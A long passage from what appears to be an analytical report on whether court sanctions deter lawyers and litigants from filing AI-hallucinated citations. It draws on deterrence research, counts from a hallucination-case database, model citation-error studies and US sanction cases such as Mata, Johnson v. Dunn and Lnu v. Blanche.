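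Others found the opposite. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues put the same situation to people in online surveys and report, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, that fines reduced how late people expected to be. The surveys didn't measure what people actually did. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month to 96 in the first year of a new fine. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Comparing one year with the next can't show which of these features caused the drop.

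The Haifa fine was small and fixed, with no harsher penalty to follow. A court that charged everyone $1,000 for a fabricated citation would risk the same result. In the worked example, even with 90% detection, that fine would cost an average of $180 per unchecked filing, while skipping the check saves $900. A firm might reasonably treat the fine as a business expense. The French scheme could also exclude people, much as lawyers can be referred for discipline as well as fined, so nobody could assume that the fine was the worst that would happen.

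Many people comply even when the expected penalty is far too low to explain it. The economist Winston Harrington described this pattern, now called the Harrington paradox, in US environmental regulation in 1988. Regulators inspected firms rarely, seldom punished the violations they found and imposed fines that were small compared with the cost of complying, yet most firms complied. Harrington's explanation was that regulators inspect firms with bad records more often, so a violation can lead to more inspections as well as a fine. Other explanations are that regulators go easier on firms that report themselves, and that managers want to think of themselves as law-abiding.

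Evidence for the paradox is limited. A Norwegian study in 2001 found minor breaches in about 80% of firms but no serious ones. Becker would also predict this pattern, since serious breaches carried very strict penalties. The paradox is still a useful check on the worked example. Most lawyers presumably verify their citations because it is part of doing the job properly, without calculating whether it is worthwhile. For these lawyers, Harrington's explanation suggests that courts could add some deterrence without larger fines by looking harder at the filings of anyone they have already caught.

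### People who are not weighing anything

Becker's condition describes a choice, so it fits a reckless filer much better than a careless one. What counts is the risk the person believes he is running, and someone who thinks a chatbot works like a search engine believes it is close to zero. With the same $900 saving, the penalty needed to make checking worthwhile depends heavily on that belief:

| Filer's belief about unchecked filings | If 10% of fabrications are caught | If 90% are caught |
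| --- | --- | --- |
| One in five contains a fabrication | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| One in 100 contains a fabrication | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| None contains a fabrication | No penalty is enough | No penalty is enough |

When a user who puts the chance of an invented source at one in 100 learns that it is one in five, the penalty needed to deter carelessness falls to a twentieth of its former size. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 90% cuts it only to a ninth. Neither detection nor severity deters someone who does not know that the tool invents sources.

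Being sanctioned can teach a person that a rule is enforced. In Becker's model, a past fine should not change the behaviour of a fully informed person, because the money is gone and the odds of being caught are the same as before. Czech drivers changed their behaviour after a speeding ticket anyway, and Dušek and Traxler think this is because they learned from the ticket that the limit was enforced. The size of the fine hardly mattered, and even ticketed drivers did not work out the speed at which the cameras issued tickets. If people sanctioned for fabricated citations respond the same way, a modest first sanction would have most of the deterrent effect on the person who receives it. But the study compared tickets with no tickets, so it can't show whether a warning without a fine would have worked as well.

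People learn much less from the threat of a penalty than from experiencing one. A year after the Queensland reform, which the media had covered in advance, two-thirds of drivers could not correctly identify the new lowest speeding bracket. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) similarly attributes the weak effect of severe sentences partly to how little criminals know about them. Self-represented litigants are even less likely to follow news of sanctions, because many will go to court only once.

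A reminder at the right moment may be more useful to them. In an experiment on about 80,000 speeding tickets in the Czech Republic, *Salience, Incentives, and Timely Compliance* found that vehicle owners often misjudged the payment deadline. More of them paid on time when the notice made the deadline and the late penalty stand out, even though the penalty was the same. A court could apply the same idea by putting a warning about invented cases on its filing form, although remembering to pay a bill is much easier than checking a legal citation.

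Penalties may still reduce carelessness, because an oversight often results from an earlier choice, such as a firm's decision to make do with a limited research subscription, as in *Mata*, or not to require a second person to check each brief. The prospect of a penalty can influence these decisions even if nobody thinks about it while drafting. This applies to firms and regular practitioners, but much less to a litigant with a single case and no office to organise.

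There is little evidence to settle the question. The studies here concern offenders, drivers, parents and polluting firms, and none measures how often professionals skip a check they should make. The speeding studies come closest to routine carelessness, but drivers can see their speed on a speedometer, whereas a reader cannot tell an invented case from a real one just by looking at the page.

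## What has the record of sanctions shown, and have they worked?

Court decisions are the most direct evidence on careless AI use. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the HEC Paris business school, began collecting them in April 2025, after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in law. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The total depends on how many people use AI, how good their tools are and how hard anyone looks for cases, as well as on how well sanctions deter, so new cases don't necessarily mean that deterrence has failed.

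### What the database includes

Charlotin includes a decision if a court or tribunal discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some rulings that leave the use of AI unconfirmed. Most entries concern fabricated citations, but in the earliest, Brazil's highest electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a filing that came with a fable co-written with ChatGPT. That decision came in April 2023, two months before the *Mata* order.

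Charlotin's database leaves out hallucinations that nobody noticed and those that a judge handled without writing about them. An entry may record only a warning or an order to explain, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, warns readers not to treat the total as a count of sanctions on lawyers. In a copy from early 2026, 30 of 50 consecutive entries from 13 to 26 January concern self-represented litigants. Judges warned 15 of them and made two pay something, while seven entries list no penalty. Of the 18 lawyers, two had to pay and two others faced a disciplinary referral. One Maryland lawsuit seems to appear twice, under different spellings of the defendant's name.

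On 10 October 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 entries in Charlotin's database, or 68%, came from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is particularly strong there because court information is easier to get, so the database can't be used to tell which country has the worst problem. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate list for the United Kingdom, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

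By Vaquill's count, 885 of the US entries (59%) concern self-represented litigants and 587 concern lawyers. The rest involve judges, expert witnesses and others. Four of the lawyer cases are from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October.

Worldwide, however, the quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then to 376, with 117 in the first weeks of the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may reflect the time it takes him to find decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of only 712 on 29 December 2025, so about a quarter of the 944 must have entered the database after that date. If the third quarter's count grows in the same proportion, it will end near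 500.

Late additions to the counts seem to stop within months. In July, Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 208 US lawyer cases from 2025, and in October Vaquill counted 207. The small drop between the first two quarters of 2026 is therefore probably real, but the later figures are provisional.

### Why fines and referrals became rarer

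Langham, writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, also broke down the US entries by filer and penalty:

| US decisions | 2025 | 2026 to 27 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented litigants | 308 (59%) | 405 (61%) |
| Lawyers | 208 (40%) | 256 (38%) |
| Fines and other monetary sanctions | 97 (18.5%) | 58 (8.7%) |
| Disciplinary referrals | 59 (11.3%) | 21 (3.1%) |

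In these figures, the share of cases that led to a fine fell by more than half, and the share that led to a referral fell by almost three-quarters. Langham nevertheless concludes from them that courts have lost patience, and Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) has the same message in its title.

Lay people, whom judges can't refer for discipline, are not the main cause of the decline, because their share of cases in the table rose by only two percentage points. If every fine in 2025 had fallen on a lawyer, the same rate would have produced about 119 fines in the 256 lawyer cases of 2026, twice the actual number.

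Delay is a better explanation, because judges often order a filer to explain a false citation and decide on the penalty later, so a case can enter the database before its outcome is known. The largest US penalty involving a lawyer, $110,204 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, came from orders issued more than three months apart.

The later figures also suggest a delay before sanctions appear in the record. Langham's table has 80 referrals for 2025 and 2026 combined. In October, Vaquill found 116 US lawyer entries marked as leading to a professional sanction, and at least 97 of these must date from 2025 or 2026, because the database has so few older cases. If the two categories match, the record gained at least 17 sanctions in eleven weeks, while the number of lawyer cases grew by about 100. The added sanctions equal roughly 16% of the added cases, compared with 8% for the 2026 lawyer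 cases that Langham had counted by July. Either judges referred more lawyers over the summer, or outcomes were added to old entries as the cases ended.

Courts may also have become more lenient, or they may be seeing milder cases. Early on, judges probably found an invented case shocking enough to write about at length. By 2026, a footnote about one bad citation could get a case into the database. The size of the fines hardly changed, which suggests that judges who imposed them were no more lenient than before. Fines of $1,000 to $5,000 made up 37 of the 97 fines in 2025 and 26 of the 58 in 2026. Four fines exceeded $50,000 in 2025, and two did in 2026.

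Dollar totals are less informative. ComplexDiscovery reports that US courts imposed at least $145,000 in sanctions in the first quarter of 2026, but two cases account for $139,700 of that. The tally is also incomplete, since it lists $250 for February, when the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined one lawyer $2,500.

### Which lawyers get caught

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases from the database, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025, to find out which lawyers file hallucinations. She read the orders and looked up each firm's size on its website or in directories. Some firms had no website, so she sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone. The cases involved 129 firms and public offices, of which 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers, so about 90% were solo or small. Plaintiffs'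 lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

These figures don't show that small firms are more careless, because the study doesn't give the share of all court filings that come from such firms. Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the US legal profession. If they produce 90% of filings, their record is average. If they produce 60%, their filings are six times as likely as those of larger firms to be caught. Even then, some of the gap could come from detection. A large firm with a paid research database can easily check a solo lawyer's citations, while the solo lawyer may have no time to check the large firm's.

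### Do better models solve the problem?

If Charlotin is right about the recent fall, better tools may achieve what sanctions did not. But ChatGPT's rate of false citations rebounded after mid-2024 in the Princeton experiment by Liu and colleagues, which is a reason for caution. The experiment tested eight models that free users got by default at the time, with prompts asking for documents like those in which courts had found hallucinations. Liu and colleagues checked the citations using CourtListener and Westlaw, a commercial research service, and counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. They did not count real cases that a model had misquoted or misdescribed, so the rates are a minimum.

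The rebound from 1.23% to 6.57% is very unlikely to be a fluke. If errors are independent, it raised the chance of at least one false citation in a brief with 18 citations from 20% to 71%.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, which makes an error in the document more likely even if the error rate per citation stays the same. With 30 citations instead of 18, the mid-2024 model's chance of at least one error would be 31%. Newer models also cite more obscure cases. The median case cited by the GPT-3.5 models had been cited elsewhere more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for the GPT-4o models. A lawyer is less likely to recognise an obscure case, or to notice that it is not real.

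Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the experiment on 2026 models, and the Thai statute test covers a much easier body of law. Demir tested GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, but only on multiple-choice questions. Of the six text-generating models, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least likely to pick a wrong authority when the right one was missing (38%), and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, was the most likely. Newer models may therefore be better at reporting that they have no suitable authority, but they are still far from reliable.

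Changes in the models also can't explain the earlier surge in US cases, which rose fourteenfold, from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025. The rebound that Liu and colleagues measured was about fivefold and started from an unusually low point.

### Breaking the count into factors

A hallucination has to pass through several stages to reach the database, so the number of recorded cases is a product:

recorded cases = filings × share drafted with AI × share of those drafts containing an error × share of those filed unchecked × share detected × share of detected cases that the database captures

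Sanctions are meant to reduce the fourth factor, the share filed unchecked. They might also lead people to avoid AI or choose a better tool, but the remaining factors can change for reasons that have nothing to do with deterrence. The figures below are invented to show how far the count can mislead:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filings | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,200,000 |
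| Share drafted with AI | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of AI drafts with a false citation | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| Share of these filed unchecked | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| Share that an opponent or court detects | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Share of detected cases in the database | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Filings with false citations | 6,000 | 4,950 | 4,320 |
| Recorded cases | 300 | 495 | 324 |

In year 2, sanctions lead people to skip half as many checks, yet recorded cases rise by 65% because AI use and detection have both doubled. In year 3, people check much less, but the count falls by a third because the models have improved. This is plausible because someone who has found 50 citations in a row to be correct may stop checking. Recorded cases can therefore rise while sanctions are working, and the fall in 2026 does not prove that sanctions have started to work.

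The evidence on the individual factors is patchy, but several were clearly growing. A study described by FindLaw found 158% more docket entries than before AI in civil cases brought in US courts by people without lawyers, excluding prisoners. It also found that 18% of a sample of complaints from 2026 tested positive for AI use. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

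Detection may have improved because judges and opponents are now alert to invented cases, or worsened because the errors are becoming harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation in February that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. Such mistakes are also the least likely to reach the database.

Most litigation is unaffected by AI errors, and some people conclude from the small totals that there is little to deter. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the software company Clio, compares about 955 documented US cases with some 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or one in 41,000. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) makes a similar point, and Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were that many cases, "all things considered". But one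 in 41,000 is not the error rate of people who use AI, because the 40 million include many lawsuits in which nobody used AI or cited any case law, and the 955 include only the errors that someone caught.

### Judges who think earlier sanctions failed

Some judges have found earlier sanctions too light. In February 2025, a federal court in Indiana wrote in *Mid Central Operating Engineers Health and Welfare Fund v. HoosierVac* that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Liu and colleagues quote this line and cite a June 2025 Virginia ruling, *Powhatan County School Board v. Skinger*, alongside it.

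A judge who makes this inference sees only the lawyers whom earlier sanctions did not deter. Lawyers who read about *Mata* and then checked their citations do not come before the court for false ones. The judge would therefore underrate the sanctions, just as a doctor who saw only the vaccinated patients who fell ill would underrate the vaccine.

The timing also weakens the claim. Langham's figures show only 48 US decisions about hallucinations in 2023 and 2024 combined, and Vaquill's show that just 18 of the US entries from those years involved lawyers. Very few US lawyers had faced any penalty for this when the Indiana court wrote. Speeding studies and police experiments on the certainty of punishment suggest that the weak deterrence of those years could as easily have come from the tiny chance of a penalty as from its size. The judge in *HoosierVac* was still entitled to think that the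 existing response left too many false citations in circulation, but the record can't show that larger fines would have removed them.

### Lawyers who are caught again

Repeat offences are evidence of whether punishment changes the behaviour of the person punished (specific deterrence). Five lawyers, all solo or in small firms, appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. If lapses were spread at random across the US profession, almost nobody would appear twice, so lawyers who have been caught once are at much higher risk than the average lawyer. They may have worse habits or heavier workloads, and judges and opponents may examine their later filings more closely.

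This still doesn't show that their first sanction failed. One of the five, a family lawyer, was involved in four cases within 30 days, and could easily have filed the papers in all four before receiving any of the orders. It is fairer to look only at what people file after a court or opponent has caught them. Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, reported one plain failure in June 2026. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had cited fake cases, and their corrected brief contained more of them.

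Three of the 30 self-represented litigants in the January sample are listed with a "(2)" after the case name, apparently because the database already had a decision from the same lawsuit. The judge struck out the filings in one of these cases, but the other two ended in a warning. Under an enforcement pyramid, the sanction would normally be heavier the second time, although the earlier decisions may have been too recent for the litigants to act on.

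For lawyers, the response seems to depend on what they do after they are caught. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recently resolved US cases and found that serious consequences were much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others or repeated the misconduct than when they promptly admitted it. In many of the 23 sanctions cases that Belanger (2025) reviewed in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, judges noted that admitting AI use was the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty.

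Lawyers may find it easier to be candid about small mistakes, so some of Feldman's gap could reflect how serious the errors were.

### Why lawyers say they did it

In September 2025 the news site 404 Media published the explanations of 18 lawyers whom courts had caught using AI. In Pfefferkorn's summary of the article, lawyers struggle with heavy caseloads, illness or caring duties at home, pressure to use AI, and co-counsel, junior lawyers and support staff whose work they can't always trust. Liu and colleagues cite three cases in which lawyers said they had lacked the time to check. Langham also mentions lawyers who blamed the tool or denied everything. In many of the cases Pfefferkorn read, the lawyer had not understood that AI could produce inaccurate results.

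Courts should treat these accounts with some suspicion, because a lawyer who claims ignorance is asking the judge to find carelessness instead of recklessness. But if the accounts are even roughly true, a credible threat of sanctions could have changed the behaviour of the lawyers who were short of time, though not of those who did not know the risk. Where a lawyer signed a colleague's work without reading it, the firm may be the party that needs the incentive.

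### A study that would settle the question

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions Oliver Roberts's proposal to require US courts to report every AI-related sanction to the judiciary's administrative office. These reports would show how many sanctioned cases are missing from Charlotin's database, but not how many false citations nobody catches.

To measure how often filings contain citation errors, researchers would have to check filings that nobody has challenged. They could draw a random sample of new filings from a group of courts each month and look up every citation themselves, so the count wouldn't depend on whether anyone had noticed or reported the errors. They would need the same count for filings from before 2022, because people make mistakes without AI. Liu and colleagues' checking system found several citation errors in briefs written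 before lawyers had language models.

Researchers would then have to assign the courts' policies at random. Suppose 80 courts agree to take part, and a lottery divides them into four equal groups. The first group announces that clerks will look up the citations in one filing out of five, the second publishes a schedule of heavier penalties, the third does both, and the fourth changes nothing. Comparing the groups' rates of false citations would separate the effect of likelier detection from that of heavier penalties, which is not possible with existing court data. If 1% of filings contain a false citation, researchers would need about 4,700 filings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%. In practice they would need more, because filings from the same court resemble one another and many lawyers work in several courts.

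Many US courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges fine a lawyer for a first lapse while others only give a warning. Researchers could compare the later filings of both groups of lawyers, checking all of them equally closely, to see whether a fine adds anything to the effect of being caught. The Czech speeding study left that question open. The 587 US lawyer cases in the October database may be too few for a clear answer, since only some of those lawyers would repeat the lapse.

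## How far up the ladder have US courts gone with lawyers?

US courts have suspended lawyers and barred them from particular courts, but most of the lawyers they sanction pay a few thousand dollars and carry on practising. The severity of the sanction depends little on the number of fake citations and more on what the lawyer knew beforehand, what they did after someone noticed, and which judge heard the case.

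### Warnings and fines

The mildest response is a warning. In *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe*, a federal judge in California found that a lawyer's motion cited three nonexistent cases and only warned that more could bring sanctions. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, an Oregon judge imposed no sanctions because the lawyers had already taken or promised adequate steps to fix the problem.

Rodriguez lists 50 federal cases, from *Mata* in June 2023 to November 2025, in which judges decided whether to sanction lawyers under Rule 11 for filing hallucinations. The list leaves out cases that ended in a warning, so it makes courts look stricter than they are. Judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in 43 of the 50, used other powers in two and imposed nothing in five. Most judges required much less fault than the law professor Jessica Gunder had predicted in 2024. She expected courts to punish fake citations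 only if a lawyer lied knowingly or was deliberately indifferent to obvious facts.

Judges imposed fines in 31 of the 43 cases, and the median total was $2,000 per case. They often divided the fine by role. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, which involved eight invented cases, the lawyer who drafted the motions paid $3,000 and two colleagues whose names appeared on them paid $1,000 each.

The size of the fine is a poor measure of how much trouble a lawyer is in. In *Buchanan v. Vuori*, the court imposed the smallest fine on the list, $250, but it also referred the lawyer for discipline, struck out a filing and found the lawyer unfit to represent a class of claimants. Judges made disciplinary referrals in 13 of the 43 cases.

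### Paying the other side's costs

Costs orders can be much larger than fines because they depend on the opponent's bill. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, an Oklahoma case, a lawyer used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and did not check the citations it had altered. The judge found 28 false or misleading citations in 11 filings. He fined three lawyers $6,000 in total and ordered the firms on their side to repay the $23,495.90 the defence had spent.

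In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a Florida lawyer filed invented cases or quotations in seven papers across four related lawsuits. The judge imposed no fine but ordered him to pay $85,567.75 in fees and costs, dismissed the case and referred him for discipline. The lawyer also had to attach the order to every complaint he filed in that district for two years.

These sums aren't proportional to the number of errors. A judge in Puerto Rico found at least 55 defective citations in a soccer league's filings and ordered $24,492.10, about the same as in *Mattox*. The Oregon penalty in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* was larger than any of these. In early 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a $30,000 fine, four times the largest on Rodriguez's list.

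Costs orders can make skipping checks unprofitable where a small fine would not. In the earlier worked example, where one unchecked filing in five is tainted and detection is 10%, a lawyer with seven tainted filings has skipped about 35 checks and saved $31,500. He has a 52% chance of being caught on at least one of the seven. If that discovery exposes the other six, a bill as large as the one in *ByoPlanet* would cost him about $44,600 on average, which is more than he saved. A single $5,000 fine would cost him about $2,600 on average.

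### Removal from the case

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco of the federal court in northern Alabama decided that monetary sanctions were not enough. According to *Reasonable or Overreach* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025), a partner at a national law firm had used ChatGPT, against the firm's policy, to add citations to two routine discovery motions, and five of the citations were false. The colleague who signed the motions did not recheck the partner's additions, and the head of their practice group skimmed one motion without looking at its citations. Neither knew that the partner had used ChatGPT.

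Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made each of them send the order to their clients, their colleagues, and the opposing lawyers and judges in their other active cases. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, she wrote that fabricating authority "demands substantially greater accountability than the reprimands and modest fines". If Nagin is right about the force of other people's disapproval, having to send the order to clients may have been the harshest part of the sanction.

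In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, lawyers on both sides cited cases that did not exist. Kathleen Wilson, who represented the plaintiff in a dispute over legal fees, cited two in a brief she drafted with an AI program. Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, cited four from research software that she knew was not designed to cover Mississippi law.

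Judge Sharion Aycock found that Wilson and Williams had acted in bad faith. She barred them from appearing in the district for two years and fined Wilson $2,500 and Williams $3,500. She also fined the two local lawyers who had lent their signatures $1,000 each, removed them from the case and reported all four lawyers to their state bars. Six months earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025), she had ordered another lawyer to pay more than $20,000 and take a training course.

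The clients in *Withers* also suffered for their lawyers' conduct. Aycock cancelled the trial and gave both sides 60 days to find new lawyers. She acknowledged the hardship but thought the seriousness of the misconduct outweighed it.

### Suspension

The most fully reasoned suspension is in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Two California immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, represented asylum seekers there. Sethi signed an opening brief that an unlicensed law graduate had written, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited. The brief contained two invented cases and two false quotations, none of which the government's lawyers mentioned in their reply.

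Rounds noticed the invented cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then told the court that "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder" were typographical errors for *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The real cases had quite different references and did not support the brief's points. At the hearing Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was "possible". The judges also found five citations to nonexistent cases in two other briefs Sethi had filed. When he corrected one of those briefs, he called the citations "errors" without disclosing that the cases had never existed.

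The asylum seekers won their appeal despite their lawyers' lies, but the court suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months. According to *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication*, a law firm's commentary, the court also fined them $2,500 each and made them send the order to clients, opponents, judges and colleagues. For two years, every lawyer at their firm must state under oath in each filing whether they used AI and confirm that the signer has checked the citations. The judges stressed that they were not punishing the use of AI, because a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false citation, whatever its source. According to the court's summary, the sanctions were severe because the lawyers were repeatedly dishonest, and an early, full disclosure might have led to lesser ones.

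Losing a licence, even temporarily, stops a lawyer from practising anywhere in that state, while a suspension from one court does not. Few AI cases have led to this. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that the California bar's hearing department suspended a lawyer for a year but required her to serve only 30 days. She had denied that AI caused the errors in her motion. The Nebraska Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely after 57 of the 63 citations in a divorce appeal proved defective, according to *AI Hallucinations News*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site. He first claimed to have uploaded the wrong version of the brief while travelling.

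Florida's two-year suspension of Thomas Neusom looks like the harshest fixed penalty, but fake citations were only part of the reason for it. LawNext's *Federal court suspends Florida attorney over filing fabricated cases hallucinated by AI* (2024) reports that a federal court suspended him for one year in March 2024. The state supreme court later imposed the two years. According to the disciplinary findings reviewed in Artigliere's *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context* (2026), Neusom had ignored court orders, repeated arguments that judges had already rejected, filed for bankruptcy in bad faith to avoid an eviction, missed his disciplinary hearing and failed to correct the fake citations after his opponent pointed them out. Artigliere fairly concludes that the case is no precedent for suspending someone over a single hallucination.

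### What pushes the penalty up

Lying after the error is discovered most clearly leads to a heavier sanction, as Feldman's review suggested. It led to the suspension in *Lnu* and counted against the lawyers in Nebraska and California. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit said it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

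Wilson and Williams both admitted using AI once Aycock questioned the citations, yet their two-year bar was four times as long as the suspension for the two lawyers who misled the Ninth Circuit. A ban's length is a poor measure of how much it harms a lawyer's practice, which partly explains the difference. Williams had never had another case in Mississippi, while Sethi's firm depends on immigration work, which often reaches the federal appeals courts.

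Aycock also had reasons to doubt them. Williams kept insisting that her legal points were correct even though the cases were fake. Wilson apologized in January 2026, but in March she filed more invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Aycock said she could not consider these later filings in setting the sanction, but she concluded that the apology had been insincere.

Repeated errors count against a lawyer even within one lawsuit. Wilson's errors ran through several filings and Williams's through two, and the judge treated both as a pattern rather than a slip. The Fifth Circuit said in *Fletcher* that pleading ignorance of the risks was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been. Aycock did not believe Wilson's claim that she had never heard of hallucinations.

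Prior warnings can count against a lawyer. Williams's firm required its lawyers to verify the software's output, and she had attended training on AI, so Aycock treated her failure to verify as deliberate disregard. Manasco reasoned the same way about the partner in *Johnson*. A sensible firm policy therefore makes it easier to punish the firm's lawyers who ignore it.

The harm done affects sanctions much less than one might expect. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case that Rodriguez describes, a trial judge denied the wife's request to reopen the divorce by signing an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared using nonexistent cases. A ruling based on fake cases is about as bad as the harm gets. On appeal the lawyer cited eleven more authorities that were fake or irrelevant, and the appeals court fined him $2,500. The three lawyers in *Johnson* received far heavier sanctions, although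 their opponents spotted the errors and nobody was misled for long.

### Must a judge find bad faith?

In all 50 of Rodriguez's cases, the judge raised sanctions without waiting for the other side to ask. Federal courts disagree about how much fault a judge must find when acting on their own initiative, so this disagreement matters in nearly every hallucination case.

The disagreement comes from the history of Rule 11. Until 1983 the rule punished only subjective bad faith, and judges rarely used it. An amendment that year required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry and obliged judges to sanction any breach. Critics said that this discouraged novel legal arguments. A further amendment in 1993 made sanctions optional again, limited them to what deterrence requires and added the 21-day withdrawal period, or safe harbour. The safe harbour does not apply when a judge acts without a request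 from the other side. The drafting committee said that judges would ordinarily do so only in situations "akin to a contempt of court".

Most appeals courts still ask only whether the lawyer behaved reasonably, even when the judge acts on their own initiative. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct akin to contempt. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, goes furthest by requiring bad faith, the test Castel applied in *Mata*. It adopted that test in 2003 in *In re Pennie & Edmonds*, a trademark case in which the lawyers had let a client submit a false affidavit. The majority thought that lawyers who had no chance to withdraw a filing needed more protection, because they would otherwise hold back arguments that a judge might later call unreasonable. Judge Underhill dissented, arguing that the committee had only predicted when judges would act, without restricting them.

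Two cases with three invented citations each show the difference. In *United States v. Cohen*, Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, supplied the fake cases himself. His own lawyer filed them, assuming that a distinguished colleague who was also helping Cohen had found them. The New York judge called this extreme carelessness at most and held that the Second Circuit's test ruled out sanctions. In *Nora v. M & A Transport*, a Louisiana judge applied the ordinary test of reasonableness, fined the lawyer $1,000, ordered training and made a disciplinary referral. The difference in tests may not explain the whole gap, because Cohen's lawyer had an unusually good excuse. In *Mata*, LoDuca was sanctioned under the Second Circuit's test even though he had also trusted a colleague.

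Appeals courts have their own rule against frivolous appeals. The Tenth Circuit applied an objective test under that rule when it sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained seven fabricated citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*. The lawyer had said she did not mean to mislead anyone.

Judges can also use their inherent power to punish abuse, which ordinarily requires bad faith or something equivalent. Manasco had to use it because Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, and she held that the lawyers' failure to check was tantamount to bad faith. Aycock said that relying on AI output without verifying it was enough on its own to support a finding of bad faith. This reasoning lets judges meet the legal requirement, but it gives lawyers who were reckless, or perhaps only careless, the same label as lawyers who lied, and a graduated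 scale depends on telling them apart.

### Rodriguez's amendments

Rodriguez proposes to settle the dispute by writing into Rule 11 one test of reasonableness that applies whoever raises the problem. The draft also lets judges order costs on their own initiative, which the rule now allows only on an opponent's successful motion. Judges already ordered costs in ten of the 43 sanctioned cases, sometimes under other powers, so this change would mostly give existing practice a firmer legal basis.

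The most contentious proposal would remove the 21-day safe harbour for citing nonexistent authorities. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer who withdraws fake citations within that period, escapes any penalty and files more without changing how he works. His opponent can't recover the money spent uncovering the first batch. Under the draft, the opponent could seek sanctions at once, with a sworn statement of the efforts made to find the cases. The judge could treat a prompt withdrawal as mitigation but would no longer have to excuse the fake citations.

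The best argument for keeping the safe harbour is that guaranteed immunity gives lawyers a stronger reason to admit a mistake than a possible reduction in sanctions does. The lawyers in *Mata* and *Lnu* got into the most trouble for not admitting theirs. Rodriguez's list can't show how well the safe harbour works, because there is no sanctions decision when a lawyer withdraws a filing in time. Limiting the safe harbour to a lawyer's first such withdrawal, with a record of it for later judges, would deal with the hypothetical repeat offender while keeping the incentive to admit mistakes.

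The draft also keeps the exemption for discovery. To punish the lawyers in a case like *Johnson v. Dunn*, a judge would still have to use the court's inherent power and find something like bad faith.

### Do some sanctions go too far?

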